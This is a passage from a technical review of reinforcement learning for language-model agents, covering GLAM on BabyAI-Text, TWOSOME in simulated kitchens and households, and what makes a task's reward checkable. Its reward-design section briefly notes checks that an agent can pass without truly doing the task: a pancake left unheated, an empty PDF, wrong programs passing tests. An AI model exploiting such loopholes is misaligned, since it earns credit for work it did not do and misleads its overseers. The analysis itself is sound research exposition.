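The environment, BabyAI-Text, is a text version of BabyAI, a 2019 platform for studying how agents learn to follow instructions. Each episode takes place in a room of 8 by 8 tiles, where the simulator randomly places the agent and keys, balls, boxes and doors in six colors. Eight objects are distractors, which are irrelevant to the task but can block the way. The agent sees only the 6-by-6 area in front of it and has six commands: "turn left", "turn right", "go forward", "pick up", "drop" and "toggle", which opens doors.

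BabyAI gives the agent this view as three grids of numbers. BabyAI-Text turns it into sentences such as "You see a green ball 3 steps forward". The wording follows conventions that aren't clear from ordinary English. For example, an object "1 step forward" is directly in front of the agent, so the agent should pick it up without moving. In most text games, everything in a room is within reach, so the model would have no distances to learn.

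The five types of task are going to an object, picking one up, putting one next to another, picking one up and going to another in a stated order, and unlocking a door. Unlocking a door is the hardest. The agent has to find the key that matches the door's color, carry it to the door and use "toggle", but the goal mentions only the door.

If the agent completes the task after $N$ of the $H$ steps allowed, it receives

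$$r = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{N}{H}$$

and it receives 0 at every other step. With a limit of 100 steps, finishing in 10 earns 0.91 and finishing in 90 earns 0.19. An agent that runs out of time earns nothing, whether it was one tile from its target or never moved. During training, Carta and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 20 to strengthen the signal.

### From a prompt to a command

At each step the model receives a prompt containing the six commands, the goal, the three latest observations and the two commands issued between them. In one test prompt, the goal is to pick up a green box that is 2 steps to the right, so the correct command is "turn right".

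Carta and colleagues had the model score each of the six commands as a possible continuation of the prompt. This always gives a valid command, whereas letting the model write freely requires a rule to convert odd phrasing into one. Scoring also works with any list of commands and uses the model's existing output layer, so there is no need to replace that layer with a new one that has six outputs, one per command.

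The score of a command $a$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ after prompt $x$ is the sum of its log probabilities, and a softmax turns the six scores into the policy:

$$\ell(a) = \sum_k \log P_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}), \qquad \pi_\theta(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\ell(b)}}$$

where $b$ runs over all six commands. Since $e^{\ell(a)}$ is just the probability of the command's text, the softmax divides each probability by their total. Suppose the model gives "turn right" a probability of 6 in a billion, "go forward" 3 in a billion, "turn left" 1 in a billion and the rest almost nothing. The policy then chooses among the first three with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A longer command tends to get a lower score because each extra token multiplies in another probability below 1, a bias that the later method TWOSOME corrects.

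A misprint in the paper's equation puts the probabilities in the denominator instead of their logarithms, so the results would not add up to 1 if implemented as written. In an appendix to the 2023 conference version, Carta and colleagues describe a different rule, a softmax over the raw probabilities after dividing them by the largest. Under that rule, the best of six commands could not get a probability above about 35%. The October 2024 revision reports the same results but omits this passage, and the team's code library, *Lamorel*, scores commands by log probability.

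The agent then samples a command, and the simulator carries it out and returns a new observation and a reward. Each update uses 1,280 steps of experience, collected by running 32 copies of the environment in parallel for 40 steps each. PPO makes four passes over these steps. The updates train the whole language model and the critic, which is a value head attached to the model's decoder. The listed training settings don't include a KL penalty for moving away from the original Flan-T5.

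Carta and colleagues say GLAM differs from RLHF in two ways. It uses the task's own reward, and the model has to discover the environment's rules, such as the rule that a box blocks "go forward". *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) places GLAM and InstructGPT in separate branches of its classification, with GLAM among the methods that use a language model as the policy for a task that isn't about language. *Lamorel* still supports both kinds of training. It comes with one PPO example for BabyAI-Text and another in which every token is an action, and users can turn the second into RLHF by changing the reward.

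### How fast it learned, and what pretraining contributed

The trained model succeeded in 80% of episodes after 250,000 steps and in 90% after about 600,000. Before training, Flan-T5 succeeded in 11%, compared with 15% for an agent choosing commands at random.

Carta and colleagues trained three other agents for 1.5 million steps. Two of them read the same text. One was DRRN, a network with about a million parameters that researchers often use for text games. The other had Flan-T5's architecture with a new output for each command, and its weights were random except for the pretrained word embeddings. Both stayed below 20%. The third agent read BabyAI's grids of numbers and almost reached 40%. Its input was easier to learn from than text. On a trivial task with a single red ball, it learned faster than DRRN.

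The 90% average favors easy tasks because their episodes end sooner, so more of them enter the count. The model mastered going to objects and picking them up, but it succeeded only 23% of the time on tasks that require doing two things in order. If all five task types counted equally, that score would limit the average to 85%, even with perfect scores on the other four. The model also never found a reliable way to unlock doors. The locked door shows the drawback of a reward that comes only at the end. An agent that picks up the right key but doesn't open the door gets the same reward as one that walks into a wall.

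The agent with random weights differed from GLAM in both its pretraining and its output layer, so comparing the two does not separate the effects. In a further test on the "go to" task, Carta and colleagues kept all of Flan-T5's pretrained weights but replaced its output layer with six new outputs. For the first 250,000 steps, this agent did no better than networks without pretraining, so much of GLAM's early lead depended on choosing commands through words the model already knew. Scoring words did not help without pretraining. A network with random weights and the original kind of output layer failed to learn, possibly because it had to find a handful of useful tokens among 32,000.

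Pretraining had taught the model something about which commands are relevant. At the start of training, it gave high probabilities to the three movement commands when the goal was to go somewhere. To test how much this helped, the researchers varied the list of commands on the "go to" task. After 50,000 steps, GLAM was barely ahead of the next-best agent when the list had only the three useful commands, but it was 35 percentage points ahead when the list also had six useless ones, including "sleep" and "think".

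Prior knowledge of left and right mattered less. When "turn left" made the agent turn right and vice versa, the model did worse at the very beginning but then learned about as fast as with the normal commands. Learning the swapped commands counts as functional grounding too, even though they contradicted the usual meanings of "left" and "right" in the model's training text.

Increasing the number of distractors from 4 to 16 reduced GLAM's success rate by 14% and that of the agent with numerical input by 38%. Flan-T5 learned much more slowly and reached a lower level of performance with 80 million parameters than with 780 million. Each of these additional tests used two training runs, and the main learning curves used four. The gap between 90% and less than 20% is too large to be due to chance, even with four runs, but the percentages from the smaller tests are rough.

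### New words, new commands and French

The researchers then stopped training and changed the environment. Each result is the average of two trained models over 1,000 episodes each.

| Change | After training | Before training | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, no change | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Unseen nouns, such as "chair" for "key" | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Invented nouns and colors, such as "faze dax" | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
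| New task: pick up two objects in order | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Synonyms for the commands | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| "Go to" tasks, no change | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| "Go to" tasks, commands in French | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| "Go to" tasks, everything in French | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Renaming the objects had little effect on the model's performance. In their main text, Carta and colleagues report a 13% drop for invented words, which doesn't match the 0.88 in their appendix table, but either figure leaves the model far ahead of the other agents. It had learned to find the object named in the goal among the observations and to move according to the stated distance, which doesn't require knowing what an invented word like "dax" means.

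The new task was to pick up one object and then another, which requires dropping the first. The model had practiced picking up an object and then going to another, but never learned to do that reliably. Its 12% success rate is therefore weak evidence of whether it could combine skills it had learned.

Replacing the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward" and "take" for "pick up", reduced success by 87%, even though the researchers used only pairs that Flan-T5 itself had judged to be synonyms. They see some transfer in this result because the model did better than before training, but it did no better than random play. The drop makes sense given how the model was trained. Object names changed from episode to episode, so the model couldn't succeed by memorizing them, but the wording of the commands never changed, and the updates raised the probability of those exact tokens.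 Later studies examine this problem of overfitting to a prompt's wording.

In French the model did much worse than random play, even on the easiest task. This may be because it kept repeating a wrong command, while an agent that moves at random around a small room sometimes ends up in front of its target. Training didn't cause this failure, since Flan-T5 was just as bad in French before. But when only the commands were in French and the observations stayed in English, training lowered the score from 26% to 15%. Carta and colleagues compare the 15% with the 2% for an all-French environment and conclude that grounding carries over to related words in other languages. The score before training is the better comparison, and it is evidence against that conclusion.

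### Acting against imitating

A developer who has an expert to copy might not need a reward. In behavioral cloning, the model learns to predict the command that the expert gave in each recorded situation. Carta and colleagues compared this with GLAM on the "go to" task. GLAM trained for 400,000 steps in the environment, and each behavioral cloning model trained on 400,000 recorded steps from one of two sources.

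| Training | Success | Success with invented words |
|---|---|---|
| GLAM | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Imitating BabyAI's built-in bot, which always succeeds | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Imitating the model trained with GLAM | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Copying a perfect player gives worse results than trial and error, probably because the bot never makes mistakes, so its records don't show how to correct them. Suppose the model turns right when the ball is straight ahead. In GLAM, it sees the result and can learn to turn back left. A model trained to copy the bot has no example of this correction. Copying the GLAM model provides some of these examples, but it also teaches the mistakes that made the corrections necessary.

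This result fits an earlier one that Carta and colleagues cite. On the ScienceWorld benchmark, language models trained to imitate experts did worse than a much smaller network trained from scratch with reinforcement learning.

The size of GLAM's advantage is uncertain. The paper gives 99% intervals of ±0.02 for GLAM and ±0.07 for imitation of the bot, each based on two training runs. The calculation treats the spread between those two runs as the true spread. Student's t-distribution, which accounts for estimating the spread from so few runs, would make the intervals about 25 times as wide. The imitators also made only one pass over their data, and the researchers tuned neither method, so imitation might match GLAM with a better setup. Imitation requires an expert, while GLAM requires a simulator that can run hundreds of thousands of steps and detect success.

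### The cost of scoring every command

The model has to evaluate all six commands to choose one. With 32 instances of the environment running in parallel, that makes 192 evaluations per step. Carta and colleagues spread this work over four copies of the 780-million-parameter model on eight high-end GPUs, and all their experiments together took about 19,000 GPU-hours. They say they used a single environment and fairly small models because the method needs so much computation. The method also can't handle tasks where the possible actions don't fit in a list, such as writing a program or a search query.

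GLAM needs so much training partly because PPO discards each batch of experience after a few passes. *SAC-GLAM* (2024) replaces PPO with soft actor-critic, which stores old episodes and keeps learning from them. It also turns failures into successes by relabeling them. If the agent was told to go to the red ball but reached the blue key, the algorithm stores part of the episode again with "go to the blue key" as the goal. This is possible because a program can check which goals an episode reached. In another text environment, with a budget of 400,000 steps, soft actor-critic alone learned from fewer steps than GLAM's PPO but took more computing time. Adding relabeling reduced the number of steps further and brought the computing time down to about the same as PPO's.

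Other systems let the model write its command, so the amount of computation no longer grows with the number of options. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) trains models this way with GRPO in a version of BabyAI where each response contains a thought and an action. That version has commands for walking straight to a numbered object or through a door, so the model doesn't have to work out a route from distances.

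*PriorZero* (2026) returns to the language model's probabilities over commands but combines them with a search that uses a learned model of the environment. It trains one agent on 18 BabyAI levels with a reward that also reflects partial progress. In one example, the search favored going north and the agent was stuck moving back and forth between north and south. The language model gave "west" a probability of 95%, which broke the loop.

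## TWOSOME: one LLaMA model as actor and critic in a kitchen and a household

GLAM's commands were all similar in length, and general knowledge was of little use in its tasks with colored keys and balls. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a simulated kitchen and a simulated furnished home, where such knowledge should help more. Its method, TWOSOME, uses PPO to train LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on rewards from the two simulators.

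The TWOSOME paper begins with two mistakes that a language model can make when preparing a salad. Asked for a tomato and lettuce salad, the model may also try to add cucumber and pepper, although the kitchen has only tomato, lettuce and onion. That action is invalid because the environment cannot carry it out. The model may also put the lettuce on a cutting board that already holds the tomato. This would be fine in most kitchens, but a board in this game holds only one item, so the model wrongly predicts how the environment will respond.

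Like GLAM, TWOSOME rules out invalid actions by having the model score a list of commands, none of which mentions cucumber. A person or a script draws up the list, so this doesn't teach the model that there is no cucumber. The reward has to correct the model's wrong expectation about cutting boards. Trying to use an occupied board wastes time, which slightly reduces the reward, while taking the lettuce to the free board lets the model chop it, which earns some. PPO then makes the model more likely to choose the free board.

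### From RLHF to the environment's reward

Tan and colleagues took the idea from RLHF. They explain in an appendix that RLHF had shown that a language model can be the actor in an actor-critic method. RLHF has to train a reward model to simulate human preferences, but most reinforcement learning environments already contain a reward. A developer can therefore keep the actor, the critic and PPO, and replace the reward model with the environment's reward.

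LLaMA-7B had not been through RLHF either, so TWOSOME used no preference dataset at any stage.

The claim about existing rewards is true almost by definition for environments built for reinforcement learning, because they include a reward function. It is less clearly true for VirtualHome, the household simulator, because Tan and colleagues designed both of its tasks and decided what counted as finishing them. Whether most tasks outside research environments contain a usable reward is a separate question.

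The survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists TWOSOME and GLAM under "environment feedback", along with methods that collect principles from the public and train models to follow them. Those methods try to align a model with people's values, whereas TWOSOME and GLAM align it with the behavior of a simulator.

### One model for the actor and the critic

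PPO-based RLHF usually keeps four large networks in memory. TWOSOME needs only one, and it leaves that network's original weights frozen. What it trains are low-rank adapters (LoRA), small additions to LLaMA's weight matrices. If $W_0$ is a frozen matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and $r = 8$, $B$ and $A$ together have about 66,000 entries, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. TWOSOME trains 4.2 million adapter weights in total, less than 0.1% of the size of LLaMA-7B. LLaMA with these adapters is the actor.

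The critic is a small network with layers of 1,024, 512 and 1 units on top of LLaMA's last transformer block. It takes LLaMA's internal representation of the observation's last token and outputs the expected return. LLaMA processes text from left to right, so only the last token's representation can reflect the whole observation. The command comes after this token, so the critic's estimate depends only on the observation, and all tokens of the chosen command share one advantage.

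This critic needs only about 5 million weights of its own because it reuses LLaMA's representation of the text. InstructGPT's critic was a separate network with billions of weights, but it had the advantage of starting as a copy of the reward model. TWOSOME has no reward model to copy, so its critic's own weights start out random. The adapters start at zero, so the actor initially behaves exactly like LLaMA.

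Tan and colleagues set the critic's learning rate 20 times higher than the actor's in the kitchen ($10^{-5}$ against $5 \times 10^{-7}$) and 50 times higher in the household ($5 \times 10^{-5}$ against $10^{-6}$). An untrained critic produces nearly meaningless advantage estimates, and an actor that learned quickly from them could lose useful knowledge before the critic became accurate.

GLAM made four passes over each batch of experience, but Tan and colleagues found that training became unstable when they updated the actor repeatedly on the same data, so they used each sample only once. A batch contained 128 steps from four copies of the environment. They also left out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because it would change PPO's ratio even if the weights stayed the same.

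Only the actor is needed after training, so the researchers discard the critic. The adapters hold everything the model has learned about an environment, so a developer could keep one copy of LLaMA and switch adapters between environments. One GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory was enough for the experiments.

### Why long commands score too low

Like GLAM, TWOSOME starts with the probability of a command's text, which favors short commands. This mattered little in GLAM's grid world, but it matters more in the kitchen, where commands range in length from "serve nothing" to "put the tomato on the second cutting board".

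The remedy is to divide the log probability $\ell(a)$ of a command $a$ by its length $n(a)$ before applying the softmax:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\ell(a)/n(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\ell(b)/n(b)}}$$

Since $e^{\ell(a)/n(a)}$ equals $P(a \mid s)^{1/n(a)}$, commands are now compared by their geometric mean probability per unit of length. Token normalization counts length in tokens, and word normalization counts it in words. "Pick up the tomato" has four words but five tokens, because LLaMA splits "tomato" into "tom" and "ato".

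Tan and colleagues prefer to count words rather than tokens because LLaMA can split a word into several tokens. For example, it splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". Depending on the situation, "ch" has a probability of up to 20%, but "op" then follows with a probability of 90 to 99%, since hardly anything else fits. The second token contains almost no information about whether chopping is a good idea, yet it raises the per-token average.

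Suppose a two-token word with token probabilities of 0.2 and 0.95 competes with a one-token word with a probability of 0.25. Word normalization scores the two-token word at its full probability, $0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.19$, so the one-token word ranks higher. Token normalization raises the two-token word's score to $\sqrt{0.19} \approx 0.44$, which puts it ahead only because the tokenizer split it.

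The effect on a whole list of commands can be large. In one situation from the two-vegetable salad, the tomato and lettuce are already chopped and the agent is holding an empty bowl. It should put either vegetable in the bowl. These are the untrained model's probabilities for four of the eight commands:

| Command | Tokens | Words | No normalization | By token | By word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
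| "serve the dish" | 4 | 3 | 89.7% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| "put the tomato in the bowl" | 8 | 6 | 0.9% | 15.0% | 13.5% |
| "put the lettuce in the bowl" | 8 | 6 | 4.7% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| "put the bowl on the first cutting board" | 9 | 8 | 2.0% | 18.9% | 22.9% |

Without normalization, the agent would serve an empty bowl nine times out of ten and be penalized each time. Tan and colleagues describe how this can ruin a training run. If the agent keeps choosing a short, wrong command in some situation, it may learn to avoid the situation altogether, for example by not picking up the tomato, and then it never discovers the right command.

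Word normalization raises the combined probability of the two good commands in the table from 6% to 31%, so the agent tries them often enough to learn from the reward. The most probable command is still a useless one, putting the empty bowl on a cutting board. Dividing the log probabilities also flattens the whole distribution, which can hurt when the right command is short. With an unchopped tomato on the board, word normalization lowers the probability of "chop the tomato" from 51% to 16%.

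The training runs show both effects. Without normalization, the agent learned quickly at first on three of the four tasks, but then its performance dropped suddenly. On two tasks, one run in three ended with no successes. With either form of normalization, every run ended with a success rate of 100%, but the agent learned faster with word normalization than with token normalization, especially in the kitchen. In Tan and colleagues' published code, a single setting selects word normalization, token normalization or neither.

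### The rewards and the rest of the design

The kitchen comes from Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers often use to study agents. The kitchen is a 7-by-7 grid, and the agent sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. The agent has to make a tomato salad in the first task and a tomato and lettuce salad in the second, where the kitchen also contains an onion as a distraction. An episode ends when the agent delivers the right dish or after 200 time steps.

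VirtualHome simulates a home with four rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. In the Food Preparation task, it must heat a pancake in the microwave. In Entertainment, it must carry chips and milk from the kitchen to the living room, turn on the TV and sit down on the sofa. An agent with chips in one hand and milk in the other can't turn on the TV, so it has to learn to put something down first. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

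| Environment | Event | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | Chopping an ingredient that belongs in the dish | +0.2 |
| Overcooked | Delivering the right dish | +1 |
| Overcooked | Delivering anything else | −0.1 |
| Overcooked | Each time step | −0.001 |
| VirtualHome | Completing the task | +1 |

People chose all of these reward values, although no human compares two attempts at a salad. The reward for chopping gives the agent a hint about the recipe because it rewards an intermediate step. VirtualHome doesn't reward intermediate steps, so an agent that does everything except sit down gets no reward.

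People also decided what completing a task means. Food Preparation counts as done when the pancake is in the microwave and the door is closed. The agent gets the reward without heating the pancake, and it has no command for switching the microwave on.

The commands are macro-actions, which bundle many small movements. With "Get-Tomato", the agent crosses the kitchen and picks up the tomato, so a tomato salad takes six decisions and the two-vegetable salad takes ten. In GLAM's grid world, the model had to find its way with single steps and turns, so the amounts of training in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

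Tan and colleagues also wrote the prompts by hand, with scripts that turn the simulator's state into sentences, and they give four rules for doing this. The observation should lead grammatically into the command, for example by ending in "you should first". Commands should include articles, because "pick up tomato" makes "tomato" very improbable. The observation should mention the objects that matter, since language models tend to repeat words they have just read. Finally, the wording of a command may change with the situation, so that "walk to the cutting board" becomes "put the tomato on the cutting board" when the agent is carrying a tomato.

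These rules let the designers steer the agent before it has received any reward. When there is nothing to chop, the command reads "chop nothing", which the model gives a probability close to zero. In the household, a script lists only commands that make sense at that moment, so "grab the pancake" appears only when the agent is next to the pancake. Small changes in wording also affect the probabilities. When the observation described the chips and milk as not "close to you" instead of not "within your immediate reach", the unnormalized probability of reaching for the chips fell from 80% to 61%.

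Steering the agent through wording can also backfire. In the two-vegetable task, the researchers called the bowl "the empty bowl" to discourage the agent from taking it too early. This works because LLaMA gives the word "empty" a probability of about 0.1% there. But the word still discourages the agent later, when it needs the bowl. Taking the bowl then has a probability of 0.5% without normalization, compared with 7% under word normalization.

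Tan and colleagues say that TWOSOME works without prior knowledge of the environments. This is true of the training algorithm, but the prompts and command lists contain a good deal of that knowledge.

### Results in the kitchen and the household

With word normalization, TWOSOME learned the optimal policy for the tomato salad from 10,000 samples and for the tomato and lettuce salad from 80,000. The baselines were the untrained model, with the same prompts and lists, and ordinary PPO. The PPO agent was a network with 64 units per layer that started from random weights and received the simulator's state as numbers.

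| Task | Untrained LLaMA | PPO from scratch | TWOSOME, no normalization | TWOSOME, by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato salad | 36% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Tomato and lettuce salad | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Food Preparation | 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Entertainment | 45% | 33% | 67% | 100% |

These are final success rates, averaged over three training runs with 100 test episodes each. In the kitchen, PPO delivered the right dish every time, but it settled on a less efficient method and took more than 500,000 steps to converge on the harder salad. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the agent's limited view. When the tomato is out of sight, the PPO agent's input doesn't show it, but LLaMA's input still includes the word "tomato" in the goal description, so the model keeps giving tomato-related commands a high probability.

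In the household, PPO at first learned nothing. The researchers attributed this to the large number of actions, although there were only 10 in Food Preparation and 17 in Entertainment. Because the only reward comes at the end, an agent that starts by acting randomly has to complete the whole sequence by chance, and Entertainment takes at least 11 correct steps. After the researchers removed irrelevant actions, PPO mastered Food Preparation, but only one of three runs succeeded at Entertainment. The table shows these later results, which give a fairer comparison because TWOSOME's list in the household was also limited to relevant commands.

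The untrained model already succeeded in 81% of Food Preparation episodes, so pretraining, prompts and lists together accounted for most of the success on that task. The best evidence that the model learned from the reward is the tomato and lettuce salad, where success rose from 0% to 100% with the prompts unchanged.

### Tasks the model had not practiced

The researchers then tested the household agents on tasks that were not part of their training, with 100 episodes for each.

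| Training task | Test task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food Preparation | Heating cheese, a hamburger, apple pie or pizza | 64–85% | 100% |
| Food Preparation | Washing a plate in the dishwasher | 65% | 100% |
| Food Preparation | Washing clothes in the washing machine | 35% | 100% |
| Food Preparation | Entertainment | 4% | 97% |
| Entertainment | Food Preparation | 66% | 77% |

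The success with other foods matches GLAM's result with renamed objects. The dishwasher and washing machine tasks have the same structure as the microwave task, since the agent has to fetch an object, open a door, put it inside and close the door.

The 97% on Entertainment is more surprising, because that task has almost nothing in common with heating a pancake. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because Tan and colleagues give the untrained model's success rate on Entertainment as 4% in this test and 45% in their main results, without explaining the difference. For Food Preparation, the two figures are 66% and 81%. If 81% is right, training on Entertainment made the model slightly worse at heating a pancake.

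The agent was also slow on the unfamiliar task. VirtualHome's discount factor was 0.95, so the return depends on how many steps the agent needs. On the four other foods, the agent trained on Food Preparation averaged 0.77, or $0.95^5$, so it finished in the minimum six steps. On Entertainment, it averaged 0.43, while the best possible return is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. Its average corresponds to about 17 steps in a successful episode instead of 11. The Entertainment agent averaged 0.26 on Food Preparation, or roughly 22 steps instead of six.

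An agent that wanders through the rooms with a short list of sensible commands can finish a task without a good plan. Training may have led to the 97% by making the model generally more inclined to pick up and use objects, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Wen, Wan and colleagues repeated part of the test with the newer LLaMA2-7B in *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (2024). After training on Food Preparation, TWOSOME's average return with other foods rose from about 0.14 to 0.71, so the transfer to similar tasks doesn't depend on one particular model.

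### Language skills before and after

Training a model on six-step household chores could damage its other abilities. Tan and colleagues checked this with four standard language benchmarks.

| Benchmark | LLaMA-7B | After Food Preparation | After Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
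| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

They conclude that there was no significant loss. This is right for the first three benchmarks, but the drop from 0.33 to 0.30 on MMLU deserves more attention. Each MMLU question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 0.25, and training on Entertainment removed more than a third of LLaMA-7B's margin above that level. With about 14,000 questions, the standard error of each score is around 0.004, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy fell from 0.47 to 0.36 in international law and from 0.37 to 0.27 in philosophy, though the scores for single subjects are much less precise.

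The Entertainment run had a budget of 200,000 steps, four times the budget for Food Preparation, which may be why it did more damage. Wen and colleagues found no change in LLaMA2-7B's MMLU score of 0.41 after TWOSOME training, but they tested only the shorter task.

RLHF usually guards against this kind of damage with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Tan and colleagues point out that the frozen LLaMA could serve as the reference model, but they didn't try it. Doing so would have taken almost no extra memory, because switching off the adapters restores the original model. Their settings included a KL threshold of 0.02, but in PPO such a threshold normally limits each update, not the total change over a run. Whether a reference penalty would have preserved the MMLU score, and how much it would have reduced performance on the household task, remains untested.

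### Cost and later methods

Tan and colleagues name the amount of compute TWOSOME needs as its major limitation. Training a PPO agent from scratch takes far less time and compute than training a language model, even if the agent's small network needs many more steps. Like GLAM, TWOSOME also has to score every available command before each decision, which forces it to use small batches. For a fast simulator with a fixed task, the small network may be the better choice. The language model has the advantage when each step in the environment takes a lot of time or money, or when the agent should also handle tasks with new objects.

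TWOSOME also shares GLAM's dependence on a list of commands. Cao and colleagues cite TWOSOME when they note that simulated environments have small action spaces compared with real ones. Wen and colleagues object that people have to draw up the list, and that TWOSOME credits a command as a whole without identifying which words mattered. They argue that when commands differ only in the last word, such as walking to the kitchen or to another room, rewarding the whole command might strengthen "walk to" instead of "kitchen".

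This particular example doesn't hold mathematically. The softmax only compares commands with one another, so if they are equally long, changing the probability of words they all share doesn't change the policy. The objection is stronger for commands that differ in several words.

Wen and colleagues' own method, POAD, has the critic make a prediction after every token, so that each token gets its own advantage. It applies the discount factor only between commands. If it discounted every token by 0.95, the first token of a 128-token command would get less than 0.2% as much credit as the last. POAD learned faster than TWOSOME in the kitchen and the household and did at least as well in the end. It also doesn't need a list, and Wen and colleagues used it to train a model to write data-science programs, a task TWOSOME doesn't apply to.

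More recent work has returned to treating the command as the unit. In *CAPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that methods without a critic have become more popular but argue for a critic in long tasks because it can tell good decisions from bad ones within an episode. As in TWOSOME, their critic reads the last token before the action, and the whole action gets one advantage. But in CAPO the action is everything the model writes before the environment responds, including its reasoning, so the possible actions can't be listed.

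The length problem returns in a new place, the ratio that PPO clips. Let $z_i$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probability of token $i$ in an action with $L$ tokens. The general form of the action's ratio is

$$w = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{L^{\alpha}}\sum_{i=1}^{L} z_i\Big)$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the exact ratio for the whole action. Long actions then leave the clipping range too often because their many small changes add up. With $\alpha = 1$, it is the geometric mean of the token ratios, the counterpart of token normalization, and long actions leave the range too rarely. If the changes are independent, their sum typically grows with $\sqrt{L}$, so Wang and colleagues choose $\alpha = 1/2$, with a correction for the average change. Their method did better than PPO and GRPO at answering questions, searching for academic papers and acting in text worlds.

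Scoring every option is still practical when the list is short. In *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a 7-billion-parameter model with adapters to decide which of four genomic analysis tools to give another model before that model answers a question. There are 16 possible combinations. The command to use no tools is the shortest, so the raw probabilities would favor it. Liu and colleagues prevent this by dividing each command's score by its number of tokens.

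Scoring all 16 options takes computation, but it also lets them use each option's probability and reward to calculate the expected reward exactly, instead of estimating it from a few attempts. The resulting policy beat one trained with GRPO in all 15 combinations of benchmark and answering model, by 6.75 percentage points on average. To get the rewards, they ran every combination of tools on each of 2,002 training questions in advance, about 32,000 runs in total. This is possible because the choice of tools is the only decision in an episode. In TWOSOME's kitchen, the value of picking up the tomato depends on everything the agent does afterwards, so a table of rewards would have to cover whole sequences of commands.

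## Which tasks supply a reward: DeepSeek-R1, code quality and recovery from harm

Tan and colleagues could leave out the reward model because, as they pointed out, most reinforcement learning environments already contain a reward. Most tasks people want done don't come with a built-in reward, so somebody has to write a test for whether an attempt succeeded. For some tasks, nobody has found a good test.

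### What a task needs

A program must be able to tell success from failure. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, gives a minimum requirement. Each task needs a fixed starting state $\mathcal{E}_0$, an example of a completed state $\mathcal{E}^*$, and a program $R$ that inspects the environment, such that

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

Writing such tasks by hand takes a lot of work because the instruction, the starting state and the checking program must all match. UI-Mate therefore generates tasks automatically, then tests and repairs the checking programs in a separate stage.

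The check also has to capture what people want, and the two equations test it in only two states. Suppose the task is to export a report as a PDF, and the program checks for a file with the right name. It returns 0 at the start and 1 after a proper export, but it also returns 1 for an empty file. TWOSOME's pancake task had a similar flaw, because the agent could complete it without switching the microwave on.

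Many checks are more reliable when they fail an attempt than when they pass it, which *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls one-sided verifiability. For example, a correct program should pass the public tests, but a wrong one may too. Suppose 40% of a model's programs are correct, and the tests pass all of these and 30% of the wrong ones. Every program that fails is then wrong, but only 69% of those that pass are correct, and training reinforces the other 31% just as strongly.

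Attempts also have to be repeatable from the same starting state, because the model needs many of them and GRPO compares several attempts at one task. Mistakes have to do little harm, since a model that learns by trial and error will make thousands of them. For both reasons, a model can train on a copy of a customer database but not on the live one. The outcome must also arrive soon enough for the training run to use it. A program can easily check whether an investment made money after ten years, but a two-week run would end long before then.

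Finally, the model has to succeed sometimes. If it solves a task with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $G$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^G$$

If a model solves a task 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 15%. If it solves the task 0.1% of the time, the chance is 1.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the move from RLHF to training on checked answers as a change in the statistical problem, from estimating a hidden reward using noisy comparisons to finding rare successes among a huge number of possible responses.

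In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) recommends partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero. Partial credit wasn't enough for bugs in whole software repositories, which Verma found too hard for a 14-billion-parameter model. Verma then had the model learn from a stronger one.

The table applies the six conditions to three kinds of task.

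| Condition | Contest problems | Software repair | Recovery from harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check success | Yes, with a known answer or tests | Yes, if there are tests | Only in part |
| The check captures what people want | For the answer, but not the explanation | Only in part | No |
| Attempts can start again from the same state | Yes | Yes, in a copy of the repository | Only in a virtual machine |
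| Failure is cheap | Yes | Yes, in a copy | Only in a virtual machine |
| The outcome arrives soon enough | Yes | Often slow | Slow |
| The model sometimes succeeds | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on who judges |

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the checked answer

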